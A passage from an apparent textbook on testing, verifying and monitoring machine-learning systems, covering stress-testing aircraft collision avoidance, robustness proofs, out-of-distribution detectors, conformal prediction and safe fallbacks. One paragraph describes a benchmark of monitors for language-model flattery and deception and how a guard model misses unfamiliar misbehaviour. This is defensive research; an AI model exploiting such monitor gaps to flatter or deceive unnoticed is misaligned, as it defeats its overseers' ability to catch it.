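- a simulator, which runs the system and its surroundings
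- a disturbance, meaning everything the search may vary, such as gusts, sensor errors or another pilot's turns
- a cost, a number that falls as the system comes closer to failure
- an optimiser, which uses the costs so far to choose the next disturbance

For collision avoidance, the failure is usually a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If both fly at the same altitude, the optimiser can minimise their closest distance minus 500 feet. Encounters that miss by 5,000 feet and by 700 feet are both safe, but the second gives a lower value, so the optimiser can look for failures among similar encounters.

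Simulated annealing, which trained the model by changing its parameters, can also search for failures by changing the disturbance while the model stays fixed. Suppose the disturbance is a list of the other aircraft's turning rates in 20 short intervals, where each rate must lie between −3 and 3 degrees per second.

1. Start with a random list and run the simulator. The aircraft miss by 2,400 feet, so the cost is 1,900.
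2. Pick a random direction in which to change the list, work out how far it can go without breaking the limits on turning rates, and choose a random point within that range.
3. Run the simulator on the new list. If the cost is below zero, stop, because the list is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise apply the usual annealing rule: always accept a lower cost, and sometimes a higher one, but less often as the temperature falls.
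5. Lower the temperature and go back to step 2.

Accepting worse lists helps because an encounter may have to become safer before it becomes dangerous. For example, the other aircraft may have to turn away, so that the system cancels its warning, and then turn back.

If the search stops with a lowest objective value of 120, the system has survived every list the search tried, with a closest miss of 620 feet. This does not prove that no list would make the system fail, because Hajek's theorem guarantees that the search finds the lowest possible value only in the limit of an endless run, with cooling far too slow for practical use.

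Corso and colleagues discuss several measures of how thoroughly a search has covered the possible disturbances. One is the radius r of the largest ball that contains no tested disturbance. A developer who knew that the cost changes by at most K per unit of distance could use r to prove that no disturbance brings the cost below zero. Every disturbance is within r of a tested one, so it would be enough for all the tested costs to be above K·r. But trying only three values for each of 20 turning rates takes about 3.5 billion simulations.

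### Failures that are likely to happen

A search that can choose any disturbance often finds absurd failures, such as a pilot deliberately swerving into the other aircraft. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure, which requires a probability for each disturbance at each moment. At every step, the search receives the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability as a reward, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

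Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A collision that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores ln 0.001 = −6.9. A collision that needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 5, scores 3 · ln 0.2 = −4.8. The second collision is eight times as likely, so the search ranks it higher.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. The researchers looked for likely collisions involving two or three aircraft, compared ACAS X with TCAS, and reported the results to the development team. The simulator contained too many models of sensors, aircraft and pilots to control one by one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random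 number generators.

Importance sampling estimates how often a failure will happen by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets a severe storm, and the system fails in a tenth of those flights. The true failure rate is one in 100,000, so ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 flights to produce one failure. If half of the simulated flights meet a storm, 1,000 flights produce about 50 failures. Storms are 5,000 times as common in these simulations as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The 50 failures therefore count as 0.01 failures in 1,000 flights, which gives an estimated rate of one in 100,000.

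This can estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure, but the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of storms. The search also can't find failures caused by kinds of events that nobody programmed into the simulator.

### How high can the output go?

Sometimes a developer only wants to know the highest and lowest outputs a network can give when each input stays within a set range. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses annealing to find these values. The search moves through the inputs to minimise the output, and it finds the maximum by minimising the negative of the output. A step that would leave the permitted range bounces back, so if an input must lie between 0 and 10, a proposed value of 10.7 becomes 9.3.

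They tested the method on networks trained to imitate functions with known minima. On one rippled surface with a minimum of −1, the search reached about −1. But a network only approximates the function it imitates, so its own minimum may differ. In another test, the search reached the function's minimum of 0, but the network's output was wrong by about 1 on average, so this result is weak evidence that the search had found the network's minimum.

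Rojas and colleagues prove that the search approaches the true minimum if it runs forever, but they don't derive how fast. A finite run can underestimate the range of outputs but can't overestimate it, because every value it reports came from a real input. If the highest output it finds is 0.84, the true maximum is at least 0.84. A developer who has to rule out outputs above 0.9 needs an upper bound on the true maximum, which the search doesn't provide.

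SobolBox, a search-based tool, nevertheless reports some properties as proved based on ranges like these. Its description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

### Repairing a controller without breaking it

After finding failures, a developer usually retrains the model, but the new version may fail where the old one worked. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) use annealing to avoid this. In their main example, a small network steers a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipe and must keep it 10 to 50 metres away for 30 seconds. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 2,000 regions and tested 100 random starts in each.

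| Regions | Before repair | After annealing without a safeguard | After annealing with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 141 | 132 | 173 |
| No failure found, but no proof | 963 | 1,702 | 1,661 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 | 166 |

The search makes small random changes to the network's parameters and scores the result by how well the vehicle stays within its limits from starts that used to fail. To protect the regions that already work, the score also includes the logarithm of their safety margin, which drops steeply as the margin approaches zero. The search also rejects any change that causes a failure from a start sampled from those regions. At the end, a verifier checks every region again.

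Nine of the 141 proved regions lost their proof without these safeguards, and none did with them. The repair was just as effective with the safeguards. Gradient ascent found no improvement that kept the protected starts working.

Lu and colleagues count a region as repaired if all 100 sampled starts succeed. By the bound for failure-free tests, up to about 3% of the region could still lead to failure. Even after the repair, the verifier proved only 173 of the 2,000 regions safe. The other regions without a known failure may also be safe, because the verifier cannot prove every true statement.

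In a second example, a simulated car has to climb a hill. The safeguarded search repaired 123 of 523 failing regions without losing any of the proofs. Afterwards there were 410 failing regions rather than the expected 400, so ten regions with no known failure seem to have acquired one. The method did not protect the 11 regions that had started with neither a proof nor a known failure.

### Proof by intervals

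A verifier needs an exact statement to prove. For image classifiers, the usual choice is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

for every x′ with maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, f gives x′ the same label as x.

In other words, changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the classifier's label. The definition does not require that label to be correct, so a classifier that labels every retina healthy counts as perfectly robust.

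Trying every altered image is impossible, so verifiers calculate limits on the output for all of them at once. This is called bound propagation. A tiny network shows how it works, adapted from an example that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use in *Reluplex*:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose the network returns "safe" whenever y is below 1.5, and the developer wants to prove that it is locally robust at x = 0 with radius 1.

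1. The input x lies between −1 and 1.
2. So a lies between 0 and 1, and b also lies between 0 and 1.
3. So y lies between 0 and 2.

The upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, so the proof fails even though the network is robust. At least one of a and b is always zero, so y never exceeds 1. The calculation gave 2 because it let a and b vary independently.

Branch-and-bound splits the region and calculates new limits for each part. If x lies between 0 and 1, then b is zero and y is at most 1. If x lies between −1 and 0, then a is zero and y is again at most 1. The two parts cover the whole region, so the proof is complete. If the limits for one part were too loose, the verifier would keep splitting that part until it found a proof or a counterexample, or ran out of time.

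Better limits can make splitting unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these limits cancels x, so y is at most 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines such straight-line limits with branch-and-bound and adjusts the lines to make the limits as tight as possible.

Each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. In practice, they found that splitting about a tenth of the units into on and off cases often determined the state of all the others.

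Verifiers have since improved, but network size is still an obstacle. Networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, but most had fewer than ten million. Each question had a time limit, so a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool could verify it.

### The aircraft that turned back

The ACAS Xu networks have been a standard test for verifiers since 2017. ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might have been too large for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to an intruder, two angles and two speeds. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

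Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching, and both aircraft are flying fast. They proved that all 42 networks they tested meet this requirement, using less than eight hours of computing in total.

The verifier ran out of time on one of the other requirements. On another, it took 11 hours to find an input where a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. A third requirement failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the written requirement was wrong.

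These proofs cover a single piece of advice at a time, but whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they move and what the networks advise next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then worked backwards from collisions to find encounters that lead to them.

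The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters using the original networks also produced collisions. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Random simulation would easily have missed some of these failures. An earlier safety assessment had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size in which the aircraft started at different altitudes, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. At that rate, about 14 in 15 batches would contain no collisions.

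### Ten seeds and their certificates

Verification can also measure how much a network's robustness depends on the random seed used in training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, changing only the seed. For each network, they used α,β-CROWN to try to prove local robustness at 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. A network's certified robustness is the percentage of these images for which the proof succeeded.

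The networks had an average accuracy of 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks trained to recognise frost in images of Mars. These had an accuracy of about 84%, with a standard deviation of 0.198 points.

| Images | ε | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Correlation between two halves of the test images |
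|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The last column shows whether networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. They almost always did for digits, but the relation was often weak for Mars images.

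Jordan's analysis of accuracy suggests why. If each network passed or failed each image by a separate coin toss, certified robustness over 100 images would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The spread for digits is far larger, so those networks differ by more than chance. For Mars images at ε = 0.0006, coin tosses could account for up to 4.9 of the observed 5.9 points. The true differences between seeds may therefore be small, and a network that did well on one half would then have little advantage on the other.

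Ten seeds are too few for precise estimates. The measured standard deviation is 28.9 points, but if the seeds' results follow a bell curve, which is only a rough assumption here, the true value could be as low as about 20, which is still very large. The correlation of 0.311 is much less certain, and its true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Le and Cao stopped each training run when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, which helps explain why the accuracies were so similar. An image without a proof may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time. Some of the spread could therefore come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify rather than in how robust they are.

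The result is still a serious problem for research on robust training. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval. If the random seed matters as much in those experiments as it did for the digits, comparing single runs could favour the wrong method.

Le and Cao also oppose training several networks with different seeds and keeping the one with the highest certified robustness. They argue that this tunes the seed on the test data and that the advantage may disappear on new images. They also argue that if changing the seed improves the result a lot, we can have little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task. These are good reasons not to use the best seed's score as evidence for a training method.

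But for a developer who has to install one network, a proof about that network at a particular image is valid regardless of how the developer chose the network. The choice biases only the percentage, so the developer has to measure it again on new images. A network chosen this way would probably keep its lead on the digits, but on Mars images the second measurement might show that the choice had made almost no difference.

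### Proofs and rounding errors

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. They acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee a correct verdict. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

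The organisers of the 2026 competition tightened their rules for this reason. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it could both count as correct. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the output breaks the requirement only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that the verdict on such borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

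Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. A late error in a new tool called Agate made some of its counterexamples invalid. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes it immediately, but a false proof can go unnoticed until someone finds an input that contradicts it.

### Outside the proved region

Even a correct proof covers only the property and the input region that somebody specified. The inputs to ACAS Xu are a few numbers with a physical meaning, so an engineer can define "straight ahead" as a range of angles. But nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show bleeding in a retina. Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the label stays the same for images close to a known photograph.

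Each proof usually covers only a tiny region around a photograph. At ε = 0.007, Le and Cao's digit networks had already lost nearly half of their certificates on average. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change more than 100 times as large. A new camera can easily change a photograph by more than ε, and the proof then no longer applies.

Proofs can cover larger regions when a network has only a few inputs. Bak and Tran proved that a version of ACAS Xu that rounds its inputs avoids collisions if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a case where the original networks failed to prevent a collision. An aircraft can measure its own speed and so detect when it has left the proved range, but it cannot measure in advance whether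 the other aircraft will keep flying straight, which the proof also assumes.

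## Monitoring a model in use and falling back safely

A monitor is a component that checks a model in use and raises an alarm or hands over to a fallback, such as a specialist, a simpler program or a controlled stop. For example, an aircraft that measures its own speed can detect when it leaves the range of speeds that a proof covers. Most models need a less direct check, because nobody can list every condition under which their tests and proofs stop applying.

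### Four different questions

A monitor may check for unusual inputs, uncertain predictions, changes in the stream of inputs, or wrong outputs. A clinic cares most about wrong outputs, but it doesn't know the right answer when a photograph arrives, so it has to rely on the other three signs. These invented cases show how those signs can mislead.

| Case | Unusual input? | Model unsure? | Stream of inputs changed? | Output wrong? |
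|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retina on the border between two grades, which the model happens to grade correctly | no | yes | no | no |
| One picture of an aeroplane, which a cat–dog classifier confidently labels "dog" | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sicker patients start to arrive, and the model grades them correctly | no | no | yes | no |
| Specialists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and the model still applies the old ones | no | no | no | yes |

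In the last case, the photographs and the model's outputs show no sign of the problem, so the clinic needs new diagnoses from specialists to detect it.

Experiments also show that spotting unusual inputs is a different problem from spotting wrong outputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites studies in which methods tuned to spot unusual inputs were generally worse at spotting wrong outputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors of unusual inputs on 56 ResNet-50 networks. Familiar images that the network had misclassified caused the most trouble for detectors that rely only on its output. As the networks' accuracy on familiar images rose, detection of unusual inputs first improved and then got worse.

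A developer can combine monitors that detect different problems. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models, with test cases that include flattery and deception. A guard model, trained to recognise unsafe conversations, often missed kinds of misbehaviour unlike those in its training data. The combined monitor raises an alarm if the guard model classifies a conversation as unsafe or a second detector flags it as unfamiliar. With a small guard model, this worked better than a guard model 20 times as large on its own. But combining monitors can also increase false alarms. If each of two independent monitors raises a false alarm on 5% of inputs, the combination does so on nearly 10%.

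### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest monitor uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The monitor raises an alarm when the largest probability is below a threshold. If a cat–dog classifier gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 5, the probability of "dog" is 98%. Scores of −9 for "cat" and −5 for "dog" also give 98%, because only the difference between the scores matters. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier has no output for "neither".

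Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with monitoring thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. On average, more than 60% of images from other sources also got through. With a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, more than 92% of examples from two other collections got through, so the monitor was hardly better than chance. The model's answers to these examples were not necessarily wrong, since one of the collections was for the same task.

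Low uncertainty can also result from tuning. Some methods adjust a model in use, without labels, to make it more confident on new inputs. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method with five seeds on blurred photographs. The final uncertainty was almost the same each time (between 0.241 and 0.249), but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest uncertainty had the second-lowest accuracy.

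Another kind of monitor measures distance. It uses the network's features, the numbers in the last layer before the labels, and compares those of a new input with those of the training examples. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

D²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

where e(x) is the list of features, μ_c their average for class c, and Σ a matrix that describes how widely they vary. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 5 units from the average on the first has a squared distance of (5/10)² = 0.25, while 5 units on the second gives (5/1)² = 25. The monitor treats only the second input as strange.

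A distance score doesn't help if the network never learned a feature that distinguishes the new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The probability that a dog received a higher distance score than a familiar image was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had not needed to tell cats from dogs during training.

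A developer can also train several models with different seeds and watch for disagreement, which puts the differences between repeated runs to practical use. The usual calculation splits the uncertainty of the models' average prediction into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of each model + disagreement

If two models both give "bleeding" and "healthy" 50% each, their average prediction has one bit of uncertainty, and none of it comes from disagreement between the models. This suggests that the photograph is ambiguous. If one model is certain of bleeding and the other is certain of a healthy eye, the average is again 50% each, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. This shows that the training data did not determine the answer, and that at least one model is wrong.

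Agreement between the models is much less informative, because they may share a fault, as the CoinRun agents did. Li and colleagues add that models become more alike as the amount of familiar training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In their experiment with a classifier whose last layer was approximately Bayesian, more training data made it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

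### Conformal prediction

A model that reports 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate. For example, a clinic that accepts a 10% error rate could calibrate the method on 99 labelled photographs that it did not use in training.

1. For each photograph, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct grade.
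2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new photograph, compute the same score for every possible grade, and report all the grades at or below the threshold.

If the report contains one grade, the clinic can use it. If it contains several, a specialist decides.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 99 old photographs and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new photograph's score for its correct grade is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold. This holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces long lists of grades.

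The 90% is an average over all photographs. If 5% of them are dark, the reports could omit the right grade for every dark photograph and still meet the guarantee. A new camera breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies.

A weighted version can restore it if the clinic knows how the mix of photographs has changed. Each old photograph gets the weight p(x)/q(x), which also corrects the training loss for covariate shift. Suppose 10% of photographs from the old source are dark, 9 of the 99 are dark, and half of all new photographs are dark. Each dark photograph then has weight 5 and each bright one 5/9. Suppose also that dark photographs always score higher than bright ones.

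- Without weights, the threshold is the highest bright score. The reports omit the right grade for every dark photograph, or half the total.
- With weights, the 90 bright photographs count for 50, the nine dark ones for 45 and a new dark one for 5, which makes 100. The threshold has to cover 90 of these, so it rises to the eighth-lowest dark score.

A new dark photograph now has an 80% chance of falling within the threshold and a bright one 100%, which averages 90%. However, the lists of grades are longer. The method also assumes that the right grade for a given photograph has not changed and that the weights are correct, though in practice the clinic has to estimate them. If the old source never produced dark photographs, their weight is infinite, and the report must list every grade to be safe.

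### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in the inputs over time. If a clinic tests for it every day with a 1% risk of a false alarm, it has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A sequential test lets the clinic check after every photograph without this problem.

Tang's quality ratings can serve as an example: 8.8% of the Canon photographs and 18.6% of the Nikon ones failed at least one criterion. Suppose the clinic starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 18.6/8.8 = 2.11 whenever a photograph fails, and by 81.4/91.2 = 0.893 whenever one passes. If the failure rate is still 8.8%, the average multiplier is

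0.088 × 2.11 + 0.912 × 0.893 = 1

so this is a fair bet. The probability that a fair bet ever multiplies the stake by 100 is at most 1%, however long the clinic keeps playing. If the failure rate is 18.6% instead, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 100 photographs.

During a long period without change, the stake shrinks towards zero, so a later change would take a long time to detect. A common remedy, called CUSUM, resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With these resets, a false alarm will eventually occur, but with a threshold of 10,000 the average wait for one is at least 10,000 photographs. The test still detects the change after about 200.

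A drift test can detect only changes that affect the quantity it tracks, which here is picture quality. An alarm does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse, since Tang's retinopathy classifiers worked as well on Nikon photographs as on Canon ones.

A developer can also watch for trouble while a model is still training. Monin's forecasts of the accuracy gap in networks that relied on a coloured pixel are an example. The number of training steps alone was no better than guessing. Recent history made the largest difference:

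| Information about the nine recorded quantities | Correct forecasts on a balanced test | False alarms in runs where no gap appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | 63% | 75–82% |
| Averages over 100 steps | 71% | 9–13% |
| Current values, averages, spread and trend | 74% | about 3% |

Even 3% is high for an alarm that the developer checks at every step. Over a run of 12,000 steps with no gap, the alarm would go off about 350 times.

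On a network with a different design, forecasts based on weights and gradients dropped from 65% to 38%, worse than guessing, while those based on confidence and entropy stayed almost the same, at 66% and 65%. Every test run of the second network developed a gap, so the false alarm rate on that network is unknown. Monin presents the result as a proof of principle and makes no claim about larger models or other shifts.

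### Why most alarms can be false

The 74% also comes from a test in which half of the cases preceded a gap. Trouble is usually much rarer in use, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs but also raises an alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Among a million inputs:

- 100 are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are familiar, and the detector raises 49,995 false alarms.

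Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are right, or about 0.2%. In general, with a share π of novel inputs, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

On a test with equal numbers of novel and familiar inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct in use, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about one in 10,500.

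The detector may still be useful. A clinic could send the 5% of photographs that trigger an alarm to a specialist, who would see 95% of the novel ones. This is reasonable if a second look takes little effort, but a car that brakes hard for every alarm would be dangerous. Staff who find that 526 of 527 alarms are false may also start to ignore them.

If a second detector had the same rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, the clinic could act only when both raise an alarm. The share of correct alarms would then rise to 3.5%, and the clinic would catch 90% of novel inputs. In practice, two detectors that use the same features will probably make many of the same mistakes.

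The problem is much smaller when novel inputs arrive together. If a clinic replaces its camera and the detector flags 95% of the new photographs as unusual, the next 100 photographs produce about 95 alarms instead of the usual five. That many alarms could not plausibly be due to chance, although each one alone is weak evidence. Drift tests combine evidence from many inputs in this way, so they cannot help with a single strange photograph.

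### What a detector can learn from familiar inputs

A detector of novel inputs normally learns only from familiar examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a theory from their 2022 paper about when this can succeed. They call detection learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever permitted combination of familiar and novel sources it faces.

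They first prove that detection is not learnable if the sources can be anything, because familiar and novel inputs may overlap. Suppose Canon and Nikon cameras sometimes produce identical photographs. The best answer for those photographs is "Canon" if 1% of them come from the Nikon, and "Nikon" if 99% do. Training a detector only on Canon photographs provides no information about which is the case.

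Detection can be impossible even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be an unseen example of a familiar kind or an example of a novel kind. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so meeting it is little help in practice.

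Detection is provably learnable in some cases, for instance when there are finitely many possible familiar sources and a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on each of them and on every novel source that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different methods.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disprove a conjecture of Fang's team. They show that detection may not be learnable even when novel and familiar inputs don't overlap, the detector can take any form, and the number of examples can depend on the source. But they also show that detection is learnable if every novel input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags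 the rest, so it never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region.

The distance τ has to come from knowledge of the task, and filling the region can take an enormous number of examples. With 20 features and only ten divisions of each, there are 10²⁰ cells to fill. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have helpful properties of this kind. Their reply still relies on an assumption about novel inputs, but it shows that a fairly natural one is enough.

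### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object for a different reason, arguing that novel inputs may be easy to recognise in principle, but a classifier trained on familiar classes is the wrong tool for doing so. It can show that the features it computes are unusual or that its answer is uncertain, but neither necessarily means the input came from another source.

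They trained a further classifier on both familiar and novel images to find out how much information the networks' features contained. Even this classifier, using features from the largest network they tested, had an error of more than 5% on a difficult collection of novel images. Ordinary detectors did much worse, partly because they had no way to select the right features. Choosing the best features for one novel collection improved detection there but made it worse on others.

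The obvious repairs have costs or limits of their own:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of strange images helped on most tests with new classes. But it cut accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%, so the network became worse at the inputs it should have handled.
- Adding an "anything else" class works only for novelties that resemble the examples. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
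- A generative model, which estimates how probable each input is under the familiar source, lacks information about the novel one. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones a bell curve around 2. An accurate model of the familiar values treats −2 and 2 as equally strange, although 2 is far more likely to be novel.

Detectors appear to fail partly because of faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which responds to Li and colleagues, found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" inputs included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's score from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911. The paper still presents its findings as support for Li and colleagues, because its own tests also showed a gap between ordinary detectors and ones with access to novel examples.

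Tests can also overstate how well detectors work. Some developers fit a detector on images from a known novel collection and test it on other images from the same collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) repeated the test with collections that had not been used to fit the detector. More elaborate detectors scored better on the usual test but not on the new collections, because they had learned to recognise particular collections.

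*MOOD* (2026) compares 15 detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, and identifies two reasons the detectors fail. On some tasks, the features contained a clear signal that ordinary detectors missed but a classifier given labelled examples of both normal and shifted data could use. On others, even that classifier found almost no signal, so a better detector using the same features would not have helped. But detectors tended to score higher where the shift had increased the model's errors more.

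This last result makes the objection matter less in practice. It does a clinic little harm if a detector misses Nikon photographs that the model handles correctly. But when a classifier confidently calls an aeroplane a dog, the input is novel and the label is wrong, and no confidence threshold will catch the error. A developer should therefore test a monitor on the failures that matter, including kinds it was not trained on, and plan for the ones it will miss.

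### Designing the fallback

Engineers first state the conditions in which a system may operate, called its operational design domain. For a retinal classifier, these might be adult patients, a Canon CR-2 camera and adequate focus. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines out-of-distribution inputs in terms of such conditions. Some of them are easy to monitor. For example, a program can read the camera's name from the image file. But the training data only approximate the stated conditions, so an input can meet all of them and still be unlike any training example.

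SCSC (2022), guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of engineers, includes the objective that "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". The system has to detect such inputs and respond safely. The simplest check in the guidance records the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data and rejects any input with a value outside those limits. If the data contain heights from 150 to 200 cm and weights from 45 to 120 kg, this check accepts a person 200 cm tall who weighs 45 kg, even if the data contain nobody like that, but rejects someone of ordinary build who is 201 cm tall. SCSC (2022) also suggests measuring the distance to the nearest training example or using an ensemble, but warns that a suitable distance threshold is hard to choose.

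When the system detects a problem, it might reuse the last good input, take a value from another sensor or reject the model's output. SCSC describes a two-channel design for handling rejected outputs. A trained model provides high performance, a conventional program provides safe but perhaps very limited behaviour, and a simple switch chooses between them. Most of the safety argument can then rest on the conventional program and the switch.

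For example, a trained model might drive a car at 15 metres per second while a conventional program watches the distance to the nearest obstacle. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 26.25 metres

to stop. The switch can let the model drive while the distance to a stationary obstacle is greater than this and brake otherwise, whatever the model's confidence. On ice, where braking might reach only 1.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 82.5 metres. The supervisor therefore has operating conditions too, but an engineer can write them down and check them far more easily than those of a neural network.

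*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, also expects many systems to need a layer of fixed rules around the trained component. It warns that simple rules can be incomplete. For example, "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light" omits cases where a car may have to pass one because the signal is broken or a police officer waves it through. The IET adds that a trained component can need the safety system around it to act more often, which gives that system more chances to fail.

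The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state for equipment with respect to a specific hazardous event. It covers measures including detection mechanisms for switching, a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits, and redundant or diverse components. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. Requirements are to follow in the TS 22440 series, of which *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft in April 2026.

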